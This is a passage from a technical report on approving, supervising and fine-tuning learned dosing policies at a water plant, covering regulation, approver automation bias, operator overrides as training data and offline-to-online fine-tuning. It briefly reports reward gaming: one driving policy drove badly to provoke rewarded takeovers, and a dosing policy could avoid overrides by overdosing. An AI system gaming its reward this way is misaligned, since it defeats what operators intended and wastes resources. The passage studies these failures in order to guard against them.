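If every update counted as a change, the employer would have to train operators in a new policy each morning, which is hardly possible when nobody can describe what is different. Treating the decision to allow learning as the change is more workable. Engineers would review the learning algorithm, its data, its reward and its limits together, and repeat the review whenever they changed any of these. OSHA has not endorsed this reading in the rule, and an inspector could reject it for an update that visibly changes how the plant runs.

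The international standard IEC 61511, *Functional safety* (2016), applies only to the safety instrumented system that shuts a process down. Its clause on modification requires engineers to analyse the effect of a change on safety and obtain authorisation before they start work. A policy that kept learning inside the shutdown system would need this analysis and authorisation for every update, which in practice rules it out.

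A dosing policy is part of ordinary control, so updating it doesn't modify the safety system, but it can make the calculations behind that system wrong. Suppose a shutdown function fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and its designers expected the plant to need it once every ten years. That gives one failure every 1,000 years. If an updated policy runs closer to the limit and the plant needs a shutdown every year, that becomes one failure every 100 years. An approver should therefore ask how often the proposed policy is likely to trigger a shutdown, as well as whether the shutdown function still works.

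### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses continued learning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems must check them against the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Recital 128 exempts changes that come from learning in service if the supplier determined them in advance and assessed them during the original check.

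CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that such changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. To meet that condition, the provider of a dosing policy would probably state the range of doses, the largest permitted departure from the assessed policy and the tests each update must pass. Writing that the policy will improve with experience would hardly be enough. Routine retraining on new data of the same kind is a grey area, according to CERRE, which calls for guidelines with worked examples. A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, so a utility that retrains a supplier's policy beyond the documented plan could inherit them.

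It is less clear whether a dosing policy is high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that only optimise efficiency or cost, and limit the category to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. On this reading, most dosing policies would not be high-risk, because cloudy water doesn't damage pipes. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, adds that the operator must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive.

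Legislators amended the definition two months after the draft appeared. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation have no safety function. But the new definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. Too little coagulant can let pathogens through a filter, so a dosing policy could meet the definition even if its supplier sells it only to save chemicals.

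The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page doesn't settle whether a dosing policy is high-risk. Its water examples, a pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows into drinking water, are both high-risk. So is a system that adjusts traffic lights, but not one that forecasts electricity demand while separate equipment handles safety. A dosing policy backed by independent turbidity alarms and an automatic shut-off therefore has a better case for staying outside the category than one the plant relies on to keep the water safe.

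None of these duties binds a plant yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready by October. McCann FitzGerald says systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A policy that keeps learning under an unchanged design is probably still exempt, but a new learning algorithm might end the exemption.

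### What the approver should see

A list of changed parameters would tell an engineer almost nothing. A useful release sheet extends the earlier check on stored storm readings to other recorded situations and adds the predicted turbidity. An illustrative sheet for the dosing plant might look like this:

| Recorded situation | Incumbent dose (mg/L) | Candidate dose (mg/L) | Predicted turbidity with candidate (NTU) | Margin below 0.30 at upper end |
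|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water, winter | 30.0 | 29.8 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Spring thaw | 36.0 | 35.1 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.05 |
| First hour of a storm | 45.0 | 41.5 | 0.29 ± 0.05 | −0.04 |
| River sensor stuck at zero | 28.0 | 28.3 | 0.19 ± 0.06 | 0.05 |

After a week of clear water, a summary of recent behaviour would show a dose change of only 0.2 mg/L, and most people would approve the update. The row showing the dose in a storm gives them a reason to refuse. Engineers should add examples after every incident but otherwise keep the set fixed between releases, because a slow decline in the storm dose could go unnoticed if the examples changed.

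The next evidence comes from a parallel run, in which the candidate receives live measurements and calculates doses, but software records the doses instead of sending them to the pump. The run exposes missing inputs, crashes and frequent requests for doses beyond the operating limits. It also shows where the candidate disagrees with the current policy, so operators can say which dose they would have chosen.

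A log of the doses a candidate policy proposes while the incumbent runs the plant can't show what those doses would have done to the water. It can also misrepresent how the candidate would behave in control, because the incumbent's doses determine the candidate's next inputs. For example, a candidate might be set to raise the dose from 30 to 32 mg/L in steps of 0.5. If the incumbent stays at 30, the candidate proposes another 0.5 increase at every decision, and the log looks the same as it would for a policy that would continue to 45. If the policy uses accumulated error as an input, that sum keeps growing too. Engineers can partly address these problems by replaying the episode in a simulator where the candidate's doses take effect.

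Parallel runs also miss rare conditions. If ten storms a year arrive at random, a week-long run has a 17% chance of including one. That is another reason to keep recorded storms on the release sheet.

The approver should also set the conditions for withdrawing the new policy before its release, while nobody has a stake in defending it. At the dosing plant, operators might return to the previous policy after three successive readings above 0.25 NTU, or if they take manual control twice in a shift. An expiry date also helps, because a policy that lapses after 30 days unless someone renews it can't stay in use through neglect. OSHA's rule already requires the employer to consider how long a change will last.

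### Routine consent

A good release sheet helps only if the approver reads it critically. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it, gives reason to doubt that approvers will. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate gauges were in front of them.

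Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

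Neither experiment tested engineers who release control policies. These engineers have more time than a pilot and can ask for further tests, but a candidate update usually reaches them with a note that it has passed every automatic check, which is also a form of advice. Harmful updates should also be much rarer than the wrong suggestions in these experiments, so approvers get little practice at refusing. If 1% of nightly updates were harmful, an approver would see three or four harmful ones a year among more than 360 good ones. Someone who accepted bad advice as often as Skitka's students did would let through at least two. The trust that operators build up during a long advisory period, which ENEOS counts as a benefit, could make such mistakes more likely.

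Plants can measure how often approvers miss faults by occasionally submitting an update that engineers have deliberately spoiled, with software that blocks its release whatever the approver decides. An approver who catches 20 out of 20 probably misses fewer than 14% of comparable faults, at 95% confidence. It may also help to have approvers write down an acceptable storm dose before they see the update's dose or test results.

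### How often to ask

Reviewers can examine each update more closely when there are fewer to approve. Spending 15 minutes on every nightly update takes about 91 hours a year. If updates are released weekly instead, the same total allows an hour and three-quarters for each.

Weekly approval adds little error on a plant that drifts slowly, despite the usual objection that waiting defeats the purpose of learning. In the earlier model of a drifting river, nightly learning with immediate release leaves a typical dose error of 1.3 mg/L. Each day of delay adds the daily drift variance of 0.25 to the mean squared error. If engineers let learning continue in the background and release the latest version once a week, the typical error rises only to 1.5 mg/L. If every update waits 30 days for approval, the error reaches 3.0 mg/L, slightly worse than a policy that started at the right dose and then stayed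 frozen for a month. A delay that long removes most of the benefit of learning, and on a plant that changes within hours, even next-morning approval would come too late.

Engineers can avoid some of the delay by approving an envelope of permitted updates instead of each update. Software then releases any candidate inside the envelope and refers the rest to a person. The envelope could combine two of the earlier limits, keeping every dose within 3 mg/L of the offline-trained policy's and storm doses no more than 0.2 mg/L below it. This is close to the AI Act's concept of changes determined in advance. It also partly addresses the objection that nobody can read a neural network's weights, because the approver only needs to understand the worst behaviour the envelope allows, not each new network. Outside storms, using the earlier figure of 0.02 NTU per mg/L, a dose 3 mg/L too low raises turbidity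 by about 0.06 NTU. The envelope is therefore too wide when the offline policy already leaves turbidity at 0.24 NTU or above. Engineers should also simulate doses that swing between the envelope's upper and lower limits, since a steady error may not be the worst case.

A wide envelope means fewer referrals but requires more evidence at the start. It can also fail to account for effects on other equipment. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one supplier recalibrates a patient-risk score under an approved change plan. The monitoring system that receives the score then performs worse because its makers validated it on the old scores. A dosing update could likewise change the water reaching a filter whose controller was tuned for the previous policy, so the approver needs to know which systems depend on the policy's output.

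An update that fully corrected for the weak coagulant described earlier would fall outside the 3 mg/L envelope, so automatic release would stop just when the plant needs to adapt. The request would go to a person instead, and plant staff know how to investigate why the policy would add so much more coagulant. They may approve a higher limit if they find the weak delivery, but if they find that a turbidity sensor reads too high, they should repair the sensor and reject the update.

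## Operator overrides as protection and as training data

A person who approves an update has to predict how the new policy will behave, but operators on shift can watch it and overrule it. Their overrides protect the plant and leave a record of when experienced people disagreed with the policy. Researchers have trained policies on such records, mostly for robots and cars. Plant records are harder to learn from because operators often take control for reasons unrelated to the policy's performance.

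### Taking control and giving it back

At the dosing plant, an operator can disconnect the policy by switching the setpoint of the pump's PID loop from remote to local. The loop then holds the dose the operator enters. Switching the loop from automatic to manual also disconnects the PID calculation, so the operator controls the pump speed directly. *Section 8 Operation Examples*, part of a control-system manual, shows a button for each switch on the loop's screen panel. The operator can also hand the dose to a conventional controller, such as a rule that doses in proportion to river turbidity.

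When a loop goes to manual, its output stays at the last value until the operator changes it. Forsman (2024) explains in *Advanced Process Control* that when the loop returns to automatic, a PID loop resets its accumulated-error term so that the output starts from where the operator left it. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. McMillan adds in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* that the setpoint can also follow the measurement while the loop is in manual. If it does, someone must re-enter the intended setpoint afterwards. McMillan suggests limiting how fast the setpoint can change where a fast return would upset other equipment.

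A neural-network policy has no such feature unless engineers add one. Suppose an operator raises the dose from 30 to 42 mg/L, then returns control to a policy that still outputs 30. If the limiter measures each change from the current dose, the dose takes 24 steps of 0.5 mg/L, or two hours, to return to 30. If it measures from the policy's last output, it calculates a change of zero and lets the dose fall by 12 mg/L at once. The policy's inputs also need to include the operator's recent doses.

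Some switches to manual are automatic. Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure* describes a PID block that switches itself to manual when its input signal is bad, if engineers have enabled that option. In Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes*, "Override" is the name of a mode that only a program can request. A learning program that treats every mode change as an operator's objection would therefore penalize the policy for failed sensors.

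### When an override comes in time

An override protects the plant only if the operator notices the problem early enough. Suppose a faulty policy cuts the dose and turbidity starts to rise by 0.003 NTU a minute. If the operator needs 10 minutes to notice and decide, and the corrected dose needs 30 minutes to work, turbidity rises by another 0.12 NTU. To keep it from exceeding 0.30 NTU, the warning must come by 0.18 NTU. That is barely above the plant's usual 0.16, so an alarm set there would sound often in normal operation. An alarm on the dose itself, for example when it falls by more than 2 mg/L in half an hour, would warn the operator before turbidity rose.

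The fallback also has to work. Chemical Processing's *Dodge DCS Migration Startup Surprises* describes an illustrative case in which engineers move a distillation column to a new control system. Everything looks normal for 30 minutes, then the main loops begin to cycle. The operator takes manual control, but too late to keep the products out of the recycle line. The engineers had overlooked parts of the PID settings conversion. A conventional loop that has been idle for a year while a learned policy ran in its place could have similar unnoticed faults.

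Operators also need to stay practiced at manual control. At Yokkaichi they used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, but the policy has done this for more than four years, and newer staff may never have done it by hand. Running one shift a month without the policy would give operators practice, test the fallback loop and provide new data on the incumbent's performance.

### Copying the operator's correction

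Suppose the policy outputs a dose of 34 mg/L and the operator enters 40 instead. A program could learn that 40 is better than 34 in this state, that the policy's earlier doses led to a bad state, or that the doses nobody overrode were acceptable.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used the operator's action as the lesson. They trained a driving policy on human demonstrations, then let it drive while an expert watched and took over whenever the car entered an unsafe situation. The program stored each observation $o$ and human action $a^h$ only while the expert was in control. After each round it retrained the policy $\pi$ to imitate everything stored so far. For a dose, that could mean minimising

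$$\sum_{(o,\,a^h)}\big(\pi(o)-a^h\big)^2 .$$

The car had to weave between parked vehicles on a two-lane road. The researchers started with 10,000 demonstrated actions and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a small test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger, an older method that switches control between expert and policy at random, had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues warn that so little data has limited statistical significance.

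They also recorded how much several copies of the policy disagreed at each takeover, and used the later takeovers to set a warning threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started in situations above that threshold. A plant could use the same measurement to tell operators when to watch the policy closely.

Imitation limits the policy to roughly the operator's own standard, and it assumes the correction is good. Kelly and colleagues also state that their method doesn't suit systems where people can't quickly recognise and react to danger. The dosing plant is close to being such a system because it has 30 minutes of dead time.

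### Penalising the takeover

A driver who brakes hard just before a collision is right to intervene, but a policy that copies the braking has learned the wrong lesson. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore ignored the quality of the correction and used the decision to intervene as the reward:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the human takes over at the next step,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

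Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to avoid takeovers. In the main simulations, a program played the expert. It usually intervened when a separate value function rated the expert's action better than the policy's by more than a set amount. The scores below are averages across three levels of expert skill, with 100 as the reference expert's score.

| Simulated task | RLIF, interventions based on value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
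|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Two-legged walking | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| One-legged hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

With an expert that scored about 20 at walking, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12. A policy can therefore outperform an operator who recognises mistakes but can't correct them well. On a real robot with a human supervisor, RLIF inserted a peg every time after about 20 minutes of training, and it unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts.

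The random-intervention column shows how much the results usually depend on well-timed interventions, and dead time makes good timing harder. The penalty goes to the dose just before the takeover, which hasn't yet affected the filtered water. The dose at fault came at least six decisions earlier. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value function can carry 94% of the penalty back that far, but it also lowers the estimates for all the harmless doses in between. The program would need many takeovers to distinguish the harmful dose from the harmless ones.

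### Treating silence as approval

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, also learned from the steps where nobody intervened. Their method, PVP, gives the human's action $a^h$ a value of $+1$ and the policy's rejected action $a^p$ a value of $-1$, then spreads these values to other steps. It minimises the sum of two average errors:

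$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a^h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a^p)+1\big)^2\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all steps}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

The second term contains no task reward. An action that nobody overrode gets its value from the state it leads to, so the action is approved only indirectly. Half of each training batch comes from human data and half from policy data, so that rare corrections are not lost among thousands of uneventful steps.

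In a driving simulator, the PVP policy reached its destination in 86% of test runs after 40,000 training steps, with the human driving for 37% of those steps. HG-DAgger succeeded in 4.5% of runs after 51,000 steps. The best standard reinforcement-learning method reached 82%, but needed a million steps. Without the term that spreads values, PVP's success rate fell to 22%. Peng and colleagues could repeat the human-supervised tests only a few times, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

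They had first tried giving a reward of $+1$ for every human-controlled step. The policy learned to drive badly because this made the human take over, which earned the reward. They couldn't balance this with a reward of $-1$ for the rejected action, because the car never carried it out and nobody knew what state would have followed.

PVP's own rule has a weaker form of the same problem. If the operator's 40 mg/L dose has a value of $+1$, the policy's previous dose gets a value of 0.99, even if that dose made the takeover necessary.

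### How people intervene in practice

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot. The robot's immediate action was about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. They instead took over after periods without progress, and their corrections were often poor. They therefore behaved differently from the simulated experts in the RLIF tests and from what HG-DAgger assumes. In a later test with four people, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps.

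Their method adds a bonus $b$ to human-controlled steps and keeps two value functions. The first learns only from the task reward. The second guides the policy and has the target

$$r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The future value comes from the task-only function, so the bonus can't raise the estimated value of the actions that provoked the takeover. On real robots, success was 10 to 50% higher than with competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. A plant already has an operating reward, so it could likewise treat overrides as hints about what to try.

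In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) forecast where the policy's action would lead and showed the forecast to the supervisor. After an intervention, they trained the policy to prefer the human's action in the next few predicted states too. With human supervisors in a driving simulator, the success rate after 10,000 steps was 76%, against 46% for PVP. The best horizon was four steps, or 0.4 seconds. Performance eventually fell as the horizon grew, because the correction no longer suited the later states. A dosing forecast would have to cover at least six decisions to show any effect, though the display alone could help operators notice trouble earlier.

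*UniIntervene++* (2026) automates most of the supervision with a learned agent that decides when to intervene, what kind of help to use and when to return control. Across five real robot tasks, success averaged about 90%, and people intervened less than 1% of the time. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), operators can deliberately cause rare failures so that an assembly robot learns to recover. A water utility would not do this with a town's drinking water, but its operators could do it in a simulator.

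All these experiments involve robots or driving, where mistakes usually show within seconds and a failed attempt can be restarted. They are good evidence that human corrections speed up learning in those settings, but they don't test the conditions that make plant overrides ambiguous.

### Why plant overrides mislead

Operators take a loop to manual to calibrate a sensor, to flush a pump or out of habit before a shift change. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI (2026)* gives the example of an operator who ignores an AI system's warning about a pump to find out whether the warning is right. Suppose 1% of the policy's 288 daily doses are bad, and operators override 30% of the bad doses and, for unrelated reasons, 0.5% of the good ones. About 62% of overrides would then replace a good dose. Doses that were not overridden would still have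 a 0.7% chance of being bad, compared with 1% for all doses, so the lack of an override is very weak evidence that a dose was good.

The absence of an override is even weaker evidence that an action was good if operators step in only for serious problems. The procedure in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) reserves takeovers for safety and recovery, and lets mildly poor actions pass. This rule is sensible for a plant, but it means that the absence of an override shows only that the action seemed safe.

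Operators on different shifts may also take over at different turbidities, one at 0.20 NTU and another at 0.26. If the policy's inputs include the time of day, as they did at Almería, it could learn to dose more during the cautious operator's shift. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of takeovers significantly affected robot learning. In that study, one person supervised all the training and followed a written procedure for when to intervene, though the paper acknowledges that people can't follow the procedure strictly. A plant that runs day and night needs several operators, so it can't have one person supervise all the training.

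Intervening also hides what the policy's action would have caused. If the operator replaces the policy's 34 mg/L with 40 mg/L and turbidity stays at 0.18 NTU, no one can tell from the records whether 34 would have failed. If operators take over in every storm, the policy's record contains only the easy hours, and a release test based on that record will overstate its performance.

The operator's 40 mg/L does have a real result, and the replay buffer should include it, but that result can still mislead. Forsman warns that engineers normally can't model a process from routine operating data, because feedback reverses cause and effect. Suppose the operator sees muddy water upstream before any sensor detects it, and the extra 6 mg/L keeps turbidity at its usual level. The records then show the same turbidity at both doses, and a program that has no data on the mud will estimate that the extra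 coagulant had no effect.

Penalising overrides also risks teaching the policy to avoid them without controlling the plant better. Operators react to cloudy water sooner than to a slight overdose. A policy that always adds 3 mg/L more than necessary could therefore go months without an override and score perfectly under the RLIF rule, while using 10% more coagulant and slowly fouling the filter. Engineers can avoid this by using the override rate only as a warning sign and judging the policy on turbidity, cost and filter condition.

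### Two ways to use operators' judgement

RL Core chose not to train its product directly on manual takeovers. Martha White told WaterWorld that the software learns operators' choices only indirectly, from the historical records used at the start. Ganesh Rao gave the example of a football game, which the operator knows will raise the load on the plant. The learning program lacks that information.

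Suppose there is a game on one afternoon in ten, and the operator raises the dose from 30 to 36 mg/L before each game, while the sensors read the same on all ten afternoons. HG-DAgger would store only the corrections, pushing the policy towards 36 every afternoon. Including the other nine afternoons would bring the dose down to about 30.6, which is still too low on game days.

RL Core's choice is sensible, but it doesn't remove the bias, because a year or two of records also contains operators' responses to games. The logs of manual adjustments used to train the crude-unit policy could contain such responses too. Adding a calendar of events or a demand forecast to the policy's inputs would address the cause of this bias.

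Experts can also judge a policy away from the control room. In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) tested this on a simulated reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. They began with a neural network that imitated an MPC controller imperfectly. An expert compared 10-minute segments of operation in pairs and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers also turned the expert's habits into rules that labelled some pairs automatically. One rule rejected a segment with too much biomass if the other stayed within the limit. This produced 2,133 preferences.

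From these, they trained a reward model $\hat r$, in which the probability that the expert prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},\qquad R_i=\sum_{t\in\text{segment }i}\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

They then fine-tuned the controller with the same algorithm as at Almería. The table shows the best result from each version, tested from 100 starting conditions. The return mainly measures penicillin production and excludes any penalty for breaking the biomass limit.

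| Controller | Average return | Violations of the biomass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original MPC | 116.2 | 0 |
| Imperfect network before fine-tuning | 96.4 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on preferences | 106.8 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on a hand-written reward | 108.9 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 110.1 | 0 |
| Preferences from 20-minute segments | 111.5 | 283 |
| Preferences applied directly, without a reward model | 112.2 | 1,857 |

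Preferences clearly improved a weak controller but added little to a hand-written reward. The result for each of the first three fine-tuned versions is the best of 25 training runs, and the order of these versions reverses when their second-best runs are compared. The last two rows show a greater danger, as the two fine-tuned controllers with the highest returns repeatedly broke the biomass limit. Longer segments helped the expert judge future production but made the exact position of the limit less clear. Mixing 5-, 10- and 20-minute segments gave a return of 108.4 without violations.

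This approach avoids two faults of override data. The expert sees what followed from both choices, and doesn't have to plan around maintenance or a football crowd. But the comparison needs trajectories for both choices, which usually requires a simulator, and the study doesn't show how well such preferences would work on a real reactor.

### Making an override usable

Engineers could combine the two by logging each override in enough detail to review it later. An illustrative record for the dosing plant might contain:

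| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | Took over at 14:05, returned control at 16:40 |
| Prior state | All readings and doses since 13:05, and the policy version |
| Rejected action | Policy requested 34 mg/L, then 33 to 35 during manual control |
| Operator's action | 40 mg/L |
| Reason | Muddy water seen upstream |

The prior state has to go back further than the dead time, or it will miss the dose that caused the trouble. Engineers can get the rejected actions by leaving the policy calculating in the background, as Peng and colleagues did. But as in any parallel run, they can't tell from its later requests what the policy would have done alone.

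The reason for an override matters most in deciding what to do with its record. Once the plant is stable, a busy operator could quickly pick the reason from a short list: wrong dose, information the policy lacked, maintenance, test or automatic fallback. Maintenance and fallback records should not count against the policy. If the policy lacked information, it needs a new input. If the operator thought the dose was wrong, engineers can run both doses in a simulator and ask several operators from different shifts which result they prefer.

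## Why performance can fall when fine-tuning begins

A policy can get worse as soon as it starts learning on the plant, even if every sensor is accurate and the plant hasn't changed. The usual cause is a side effect of offline training. Conservative Q-learning deliberately lowers the estimated values of doses missing from the records, but the estimates for recorded doses often end up too low as well. Real rewards then correct some estimates before others, so the policy can switch to a worse dose.

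### How low estimates mislead a policy

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training of the value function:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of records, $\pi$ is the policy and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight. Minimising the penalty lowers the estimated values of doses the policy favours and raises those of recorded doses. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is very likely to stay below its true value.

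The penalty lowers the estimated value of even a policy that stays close to the records, because it adds up over future decisions. Suppose the incumbent chose 30 mg/L 90% of the time and 36 mg/L 10% of the time, and the new policy always chooses 30. Ignoring sampling error, the penalty lowers the estimate by $\alpha(1/0.9-1)$, or $0.11\alpha$, per decision. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total is $11\alpha$. For a policy that always chose 36 mg/L, the total would be $900\alpha$.

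To see how this causes a drop, suppose a dose of 30 mg/L earns 100 points a day and 36 mg/L earns 85, but the controller's estimates after offline training are 60 and 40. After each day on a dose, the controller moves its estimate for that dose two-thirds of the way to the reward it received.

| Event | Estimate for 30 mg/L | Estimate for 36 mg/L | Dose the policy prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning begins | 60 | 40 | 30 mg/L |
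| Exploratory day at 36 mg/L | 60 | 70 | 36 mg/L |
| Second day at 36 mg/L | 60 | 80 | 36 mg/L |
| Exploratory day at 30 mg/L | 87 | 80 | 30 mg/L |

The plant loses 15 points a day until the controller happens to try 30 mg/L again while exploring. If the first day of fine-tuning had been at 30 mg/L, the estimate for that setting would have risen to 87 immediately, and the estimate for 36 mg/L could never have exceeded it.

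If there were only one state, a policy that usually doses 30 mg/L would soon correct that estimate. But river water varies continuously, and in many states the first new data may come from an exploratory dose.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object. After conservative Q-learning, the arm's success rate fell at the start of fine-tuning, then recovered while the value estimates rose to their true scale.

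### Calibrating the estimates

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), changes one term of the penalty. It replaces $Q(s,a)$ in the first average with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big),$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, normally the controller that produced the records. Once an estimate falls below this reference, the penalty stops lowering it.

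Suppose the old controller earned 90 points a day. After calibration, the estimates might be 95 points for 30 mg/L and 90 for 36 mg/L. A trial day at 36 mg/L would then lower the 36 mg/L estimate to 87, and the policy would stay at 30 mg/L.

In 11 simulated robot tasks, fine-tuning raised Cal-QL's average score from 44 to 90 out of 100 and that of ordinary conservative Q-learning from 42 to 71. In a pen-turning task, the score for ordinary conservative Q-learning fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99.

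Cal-QL helped most when the records were narrow. In a maze test, Nakamoto and colleagues used data from a scripted controller that always travelled between the same two points. The ordinary method's performance dropped when fine-tuning began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With more varied data, the two methods performed about equally well. Most plant records are closer to the scripted data because they come from deterministic controllers running near a steady state. This supports using Cal-QL for the dividing-wall column.

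Engineers can calculate the reference value from the rewards that followed each recorded state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the next 460 decisions carry 99% of the weight, so the dosing plant would need about 38 hours of records after each state. But old records can make the reference too high. If weaker coagulant has cut the reward at 30 mg/L to 80, untried doses with estimates of 90 will all look better than the current one, and the policy may try them one after another.

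### Old data, warm-up data and training the value function first

Another remedy is to keep training on the old records along with the new data. If engineers add new readings to a replay buffer that already holds a year of dosing records, a month of operation will supply less than 8% of the data in each update. Cal-QL instead draws half of each batch from the old records and half from the new data. After one day at the dosing plant, it would use each new reading 365 times as often as each old one, so faulty readings from that day could have a large effect.

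In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without the offline data. In a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of policies trained with conservative and implicit Q-learning fell almost to zero when fine-tuning began and did not recover. The success rate of Cal-QL's policy also fell, then recovered, but improved little, if at all, beyond its starting level.

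The value function still fitted the new data well, but its errors on the old data grew. Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to a "downward spiral" in the estimates. If a state has a true value of 100 but leads to an unfamiliar state estimated at 40, updates pull the first state's estimate towards 40. Further updates then lower the estimates for earlier states.

Keeping the old data reduces this problem but slows later learning. Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), which first runs the frozen policy for 5,000 decisions to collect warm-up data. It then discards the old records and fine-tunes with an ordinary algorithm with no conservative penalty. In the two-dose example, warm-up would correct the estimate for 30 mg/L before the policy tried 36 mg/L.

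WSRL raised a real robot arm's success rate at inserting a peg from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. In simulation, performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly.

At the dosing plant, collecting data from 5,000 decisions would take 17 days. This adds no delay if engineers already plan to run the frozen policy for a trial period, as ENEOS Materials did for 35 days. But the water may be clear throughout the collection period, and if the policy is deterministic, the data will show the effect of only one dose in each state.

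Engineers can also train the value function on new data before they let the policy change, so that early errors in its estimates don't affect the dose. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tests OPT, a method that adds such a stage to implicit Q-learning. OPT raised the total score across 16 simulated tasks by about 22%, but this was measured after 300,000 decisions, too late to show how much of the initial drop OPT prevented.

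### Why a remedy helps in one setting and fails in another

Published tests disagree about whether it is better to start from the trained policy or rely on the old data. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the answer depends on which performs better, the offline-trained policy or the controller that produced its data. They define three regimes:

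- Superior: the policy outperforms its data, so fine-tuning should stay close to the policy, for example by using warm-up data.
- Inferior: the policy does worse than its data, so fine-tuning should keep using the old records.
- Comparable: the two perform about equally well, so either approach should do.

Li and colleagues tested this in 63 settings, combining 21 pairs of simulated task and dataset with three offline training methods, and repeated each setting ten times. The framework's predictions were right in 45 settings, and the opposite approach won in only three. The predictions were right in 24 of the 32 superior settings and 19 of the 23 inferior ones, but only two of the eight comparable ones. In six of those eight, though, the two approaches differed by less than 10 points on a 100-point scale.

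In a typical inferior setting, warm-up data alone did not stabilise the value function. Its errors on the old records grew to more than ten times those in a superior setting, and its estimates diverged.

The table shows average results for the superior settings, where fine-tuning has the most to lose.

| Fine-tuning method | Largest drop within 50,000 decisions (points) | Best gain within 500,000 decisions (points) |
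|---|---|---|
| New data only | 35 | 43 |
| With warm-up data | 33 | 47 |
| With the offline method's restrictions | 16 | 32 |
| With old data mixed in | 29 | 42 |
| With old data, after resetting the networks | 62 | 40 |
| With old data and the offline method's restrictions | 7 | 27 |

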